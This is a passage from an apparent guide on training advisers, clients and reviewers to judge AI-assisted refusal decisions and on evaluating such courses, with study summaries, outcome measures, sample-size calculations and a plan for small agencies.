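| Hold refresher sessions | Advisers and reviewers | Untested. The fading of short lessons suggests a need for them. |

Practising without AI for a week is different from judging each file before seeing the AI's advice. The tissue experiment tested something like the first, and people gave up their own good judgement as soon as advice appeared beside the picture. Reviewers still need unaided practice to learn how to judge a file, but they also need a rule that they write down their view of every appeal before opening the score.

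Stating the grounds first costs the least and suits the widest group. A client can do it in one sentence, such as "The eviction on my file belongs to someone else." If she can't, the adviser has learned that she needs to look at the documents again before anyone drafts a letter. People can also give the tool an instruction that keeps it from taking over. Nobody has tested this one:

> Don't write my appeal yet. Ask me, one question at a time, which facts in the refusal letter differ from my documents. Then ask me to state my main ground for appeal in one sentence. Tell me what is unclear or unproven in it, and let me correct it. Only then draft a letter of no more than a page, using my sentence and only facts I have given you.

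If a client's deadline is tomorrow, missing it matters much more than losing a chance to learn, so the adviser should skip the questions, let the tool draft from the fact sheet, and then check every line with her.

Trainee advisers should write their first appeals alone, then compare each with a version by the AI tool and explain every difference to a supervisor. Once they use the tool routinely, an agency could still ask them to handle one case in ten without it. That proportion is a guess, but if an unaided appeal takes an extra hour, an adviser with 60 cases a year would spend only six extra hours on it. To protect clients, she should choose cases that aren't urgent, and a colleague should check each letter before it goes out.

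Such cases also show what she can do alone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) argues that programmers can produce the same work with AI while differing in the skill they have acquired. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entry lists of supervised contests that forbid AI. The results are consistent with the contests admitting people who use AI to supplement their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice.

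Refresher sessions for reviewers need different material from those for advisers. Ordinary files would maintain a reviewer's general skill but might never reveal an error she has picked up from the system. The trainer should collect files the system got wrong, mix them with files it got right, include some borderline cases, and remove the scores. If several reviewers make the system's mistake on the same kind of file, the trainer should point out and explain that mistake, because in Vicente and Matute's experiments most people noticed that the AI made mistakes and many still copied it.

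## Testing whether a programme works

Trainers can ask participants at the end of a course whether they liked it, but finding out whether it led organisations to correct wrong decisions can take a year or more. The table lists the measures an evaluator can use, starting with the weakest.

| Measure | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People may enjoy a course that teaches them little. |
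| Self-rated literacy | People may feel more able without being more able. |
| Knowledge test | People may know their rights and never use them. |
| Judging prepared cases | People may find errors in a classroom but miss them in their own letter, or not act on them. |
| Filing | The extra appeals may be unfounded. |
| Winning | The reviewer may have reversed a correct decision, or the win may have changed nothing. |
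| Corrected outcome | An adviser's help may have produced it, and other people may have paid for it. |

### What the weaker measures miss

Satisfaction can be a misleading measure of how much a programme helps. In the trial by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most.

Self-ratings are not much better as evidence of skill. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, found limited agreement between self-ratings and tests in studies that used both. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also describes a mismatch between the two. According to *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), perceived knowledge often has little or no correlation with actual knowledge. Self-ratings are still useful for questions about feelings, such as whether a client is confident enough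 to phone the benefits office, but an evaluator should report the answers as measures of confidence, not skill.

Knowledge tests can show whether people have learned, but people may not act on what they know. Jensen, Kumar and Poensgen (2026), in *Tax Knowledge in Equilibrium*, randomly assigned tax education to property owners and officials in Ghana. Knowledge rose and spread to neighbours who had not received the education, but tax payments did not change.

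Prepared cases are the closest test of the skill a course teaches, provided some of the refusals in them are correct. In *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021), a randomised trial in Pakistan, one of the lessons led some people to label both true and fake news as fake. On a test that contained only fake news, they would have appeared to improve.

Evaluators also need to check whether a successful challenge improved the person's situation. Nathan and colleagues counted a property tax appeal as successful if the county lowered the property's valuation. They separately checked whether the tax bill fell, because in Texas a lower valuation can leave the bill unchanged. For a refused tenant, the equivalent check is whether the agency corrected her file and offered her a flat.

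Correcting some people's outcomes can leave others worse off. The Cook County Treasurer's Office calculated that large cuts in business assessments had raised homeowners' taxes for 2021 to 2023 by 7%, with a disproportionate share falling on lower-income, Black and Latino households. An evaluator who counted only the savings from successful challenges would miss this increase.

### Comparing people with and without the course

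People often improve between two tests without any teaching. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, randomly gave 605 paid online participants an interactive tutorial on AI, the same material as a PDF, or nothing. All answered questions before and afterwards about realistic cases, such as software that sifts CVs. On one of the four topics, how datasets reflect their makers' assumptions, the interactive group's score rose from 53% to 67%, while the score of the group that received nothing rose from 46% to 58%.

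A trainer who tested only the first group would have credited the tutorial with a 14-point gain, but untaught people gained 12 points. Across all topics, after Zhao and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, the three groups did not differ significantly on the topic the tutorial covered. The untaught group did significantly worse on questions about other topics, so the tutorial may have taught something general that the main test did not detect.

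A lottery is the simplest way to get a fair comparison. If 60 people want 30 places, the agency draws lots and follows all 60. With a staggered start, everybody gets the course, but a randomly chosen half begins three months later. The evaluator compares the halves before the second one starts. Nobody with an appeal deadline should have to wait for help, so advisers give both halves their usual service throughout. The trial measures what the course adds to that service. It can't measure effects beyond three months, because the second half starts the course then.

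People in the two halves may also talk to each other, as the neighbours in Ghana did, which makes the course look less effective than it is. Assigning whole offices or housing blocks by lot reduces this problem but requires more people.

The evaluator should write down the main outcome before seeing any results. Holz's registration for the trial of a chatbot for property tax appeals listed filing as the main outcome, the households the researchers would exclude, and the income and ethnic groups they planned to compare. It also included a check on appeals from earlier years, which the chatbot could not have affected. Nathan and colleagues ran this check on their letters and found effects close to zero for 2015 to 2019. A large gap in an earlier year would have suggested that the groups differed from the start.

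### Building a bank of cases

A case bank is a set of refusal letters, each with the person's documents, for which the evaluator knows whether the refusal was correct. Twenty-four letters are enough for three tests of eight, each with four wrong refusals and four correct ones. The bank should include well-written letters that give wrong refusals, badly written letters that give correct ones, and letters with a mistake that didn't affect the result. Two advisers should judge each refusal independently and drop any letter they disagree about.

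The trainer must keep the test letters out of the lessons. If learners have already discussed a letter about a stranger's eviction, a second eviction letter tests whether they remember the first. The order of the three sets should also vary between learners, so that a higher score on an easy set isn't mistaken for progress.

The evaluator records the shares of wrong and correct refusals that people challenge, and uses them to calculate sensitivity, d′. Guo and colleagues recommend comparing people's results with the best possible score when ignoring the individual case and the best possible score when using all the information. Here, the lower score is four out of eight, which someone would get by challenging every letter. A careful adviser with the same papers can supply the upper one. Guo and colleagues also suggest trying a task on people without help first. If untrained clients already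 get seven letters right, the letters are too easy to show whether a course works.

People should be tested again months later, without help. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. Discussing an item with an AI system raised accuracy on that item by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on new items that people judged alone straight after these discussions fell by 15.3 points between the first and last sessions. Accuracy on items they judged at the start of each session fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

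An evaluator who had tested people only with the AI would have reported success. One who looked only at the overall score would also have missed that people got worse at recognising fake items and stayed about the same on real ones. The study had no comparison group, so fatigue or boredom may explain some of the decline.

### How many people a trial needs

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two shares. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist, it becomes

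n per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ is the share expected without the course and p₂ is the share expected with it. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

The chatbot trial raised filing from 41.4% to 50.5%. To detect a rise of that size, an evaluator would calculate:

- p₁(1 − p₁) = 0.414 × 0.586 = 0.2426
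- p₂(1 − p₂) = 0.505 × 0.495 = 0.2500
- (p₁ − p₂)² = 0.091² = 0.00828
- n = 7.84 × 0.4926 / 0.00828, or about 466 people per group

Now suppose the evaluator wants to measure wins, and 70% of appeals succeed in both groups. The share who win rises from 0.7 × 41.4% = 29.0% to 0.7 × 50.5% = 35.4%. The gap has shrunk from 9.1 points to 6.4, and the formula divides by its square:

n = 7.84 × (0.2058 + 0.2285) / 0.0637², or about 840 people per group.

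The required number grows quickly if the course works less well than hoped.

| What the evaluator wants to detect | Without course | With course | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in filing | 41.4% | 50.5% | 466 |
| Rise in filing, half as large | 41.4% | 46.0% | 1,860 |
| Rise in wins, if 70% of the extra appeals succeed | 29.0% | 35.4% | 840 |
| Rise in wins, if 40% of the extra appeals succeed | 29.0% | 32.6% | 2,520 |

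The chatbot trial had only about 320 households per group, which gave it roughly a 64% chance of producing a significant result if the true effect was 9.1 points. Holz and colleagues did find a significant effect, but in a trial of that size a difference must be at least about 7.7 points to be significant. If the true effect were five points, the trial could have detected it only by overestimating it. Gan warns that even a modest overestimate of the effect can leave a study too small, so anyone planning a new trial should assume a smaller gain than the last one reported.

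If 10% of people drop out of contact, the evaluator needs 518 people per group instead of 466. If the evaluator randomises whole classes rather than individuals, the 466 must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ measures how alike classmates are. For classes of 12 and a ρ of 0.05, that gives about 720 people per group.

Comparing results by education and income requires the most people. Testing whether a course helps one half of its learners more than the other, by a margin as large as the average effect, takes about four times as many people as testing for the average effect itself, or roughly 1,860 per group. Smaller studies should still publish their results by education and income, because their combined results may reveal a gap that none could establish alone.

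### Why few studies measure wins

A study that measures successful appeals needs more people, and evaluators also have to wait for participants to be refused something. If 5% of trainees receive a refusal involving AI within a year, an evaluator would have to train 16,800 people to get 840 who have something to appeal, and follow another 16,800 without training. Recruiting people who have just been refused avoids this, but leaves little time to train them before the appeal deadline.

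The evaluator has to wait, possibly for months, for the appeals to be decided and then find out the results. Banks and employers have no duty to give a researcher their appeal results, and people who lose may stop answering calls. The Dallas letter trial avoided both problems because appeal results there are public. Most researchers use a classroom test instead because it takes an afternoon.

### Mistakes that flatter a course

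Counting only the people who finish a programme can make it look effective when it isn't. In an invented example, an agency invites 100 people to a course. Sixty finish it, and 36 of them later appeal. Of the 40 who drop out, eight appeal. In a comparison group of 100, 44 people appeal. The agency could report that 60% of its graduates appealed, against 44% of the comparison group, but 44% of all the people it invited appealed too. People who finish courses tend to be the ones who would have appealed anyway. Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people and analysed the 67 who completed every session and passed the attention checks, so their results may not apply to the other 38.

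An evaluator who counts every extra appeal as a success will miss unfounded ones. The evaluator can check for these by dividing the rise in wins by the rise in filing, as Nathan and colleagues did for the Dallas letters. Suppose the share of people who appeal rises from 40% to 50% and the share who win rises from 28% to 30%. The overall success rate falls from 70% to 60%, which looks tolerable, but only two in every ten extra appeals succeeded. Some of the other eight may have been justified appeals that the reviewer wrongly rejected. An adviser who doesn't know which appellants took the course should therefore read a sample of the appeals and judge whether the documents prove the stated ground.

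Results from paid online volunteers may not carry over to people who have just had a decision go against them. Zhao and colleagues paid most participants $4 for a survey, 65% of them were under 40, and the most common qualification was a bachelor's degree. A person who may lose her home reads the same material while worried, short of time and perhaps in a second language, but she may also try much harder because the result matters to her. Nobody can tell from the online study which effect is stronger, so a course that succeeds online still needs to be tested with people who have received real refusal letters.

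### A plan for an agency that cannot run a trial

An agency with 80 clients, 40 of them on the course, could reliably detect a rise in filing only if the rate went from about 41% to at least 71%. It can still test whether people learned to judge letters, and record where real cases fail. Nobody has tested the plan below as a whole.

1. **Decide in advance.** Write down which results would make you keep, change or drop the course.
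2. **List everyone who signs up**, including those who never attend. With their consent, note their education and a rough income band. If there are too few places, draw lots and keep the others on a waiting list.
3. **Test judgement three times:** before the course, straight after it and three months later, with eight new letters each time. Ask people on the waiting list to take the first two tests as well.
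4. **Log every real refusal.** Add to the advisers' shared log who found the mistake, whether the client appealed, the result and what changed afterwards.
5. **Have a colleague check the grounds** without knowing who took the course.
6. **Phone everyone on the list after six months**, including those who dropped out. Ask whether they have been refused anything, what they did and what happened.
7. **Report plain counts**, such as "14 refused, 9 appealed, 5 won, 3 received the benefit", and give them by education and income.
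8. **Use the same form as other agencies**, so that you can combine your figures.

If each test takes five minutes to mark and each phone call takes ten, the marking and calls for 40 learners take about 17 hours. Logging their refusals might add another day. The table lists suggested ways to act on the results.

| What the agency finds | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Learners challenge more wrong letters and no more correct ones | Keep the course |
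| Learners challenge more of both | Add correct refusals to the practice, and spend more time on checking documents |
| Learners do well at first but not after three months | Move the lesson to the moment of refusal, in a short appointment or on a card |
| Learners judge well but don't appeal | Help with forms and deadlines instead of teaching more |
| Clients appeal on proven grounds and lose | Take the files to the regulator |
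| Clients win but nothing changes | Ask for each remedy by name in the appeal |
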